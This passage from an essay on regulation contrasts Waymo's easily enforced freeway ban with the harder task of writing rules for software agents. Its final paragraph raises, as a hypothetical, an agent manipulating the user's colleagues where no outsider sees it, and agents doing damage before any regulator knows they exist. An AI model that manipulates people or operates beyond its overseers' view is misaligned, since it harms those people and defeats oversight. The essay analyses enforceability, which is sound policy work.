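The freeway ban was easy to enforce. A car breaks it the moment it enters a freeway, so the ban is a safety property, and the routing software can act as a gate by refusing any route that includes one. Police can also see a breach without access to Waymo's records. Because the ban left most of the business intact, Waymo had little to gain by resisting it. The state could also enforce it without waiting for engineers to find and repair the fault.

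Even a narrow restriction can have a downside. Waymo calculates that its cars have been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, passengers who switch to human drivers there may be less safe.

Regulators could write similar rules for some software agents. A bank can check every payment against the rule "No transfer above $500 without the user's confirmation", because the limit is clear. A rule against manipulating the user's colleagues would be harder to enforce, because manipulation has no clear boundary and often nobody outside the conversation would see a breach. Most agents also don't need a permit, so a regulator may not know that an agent exists until it has done some damage.
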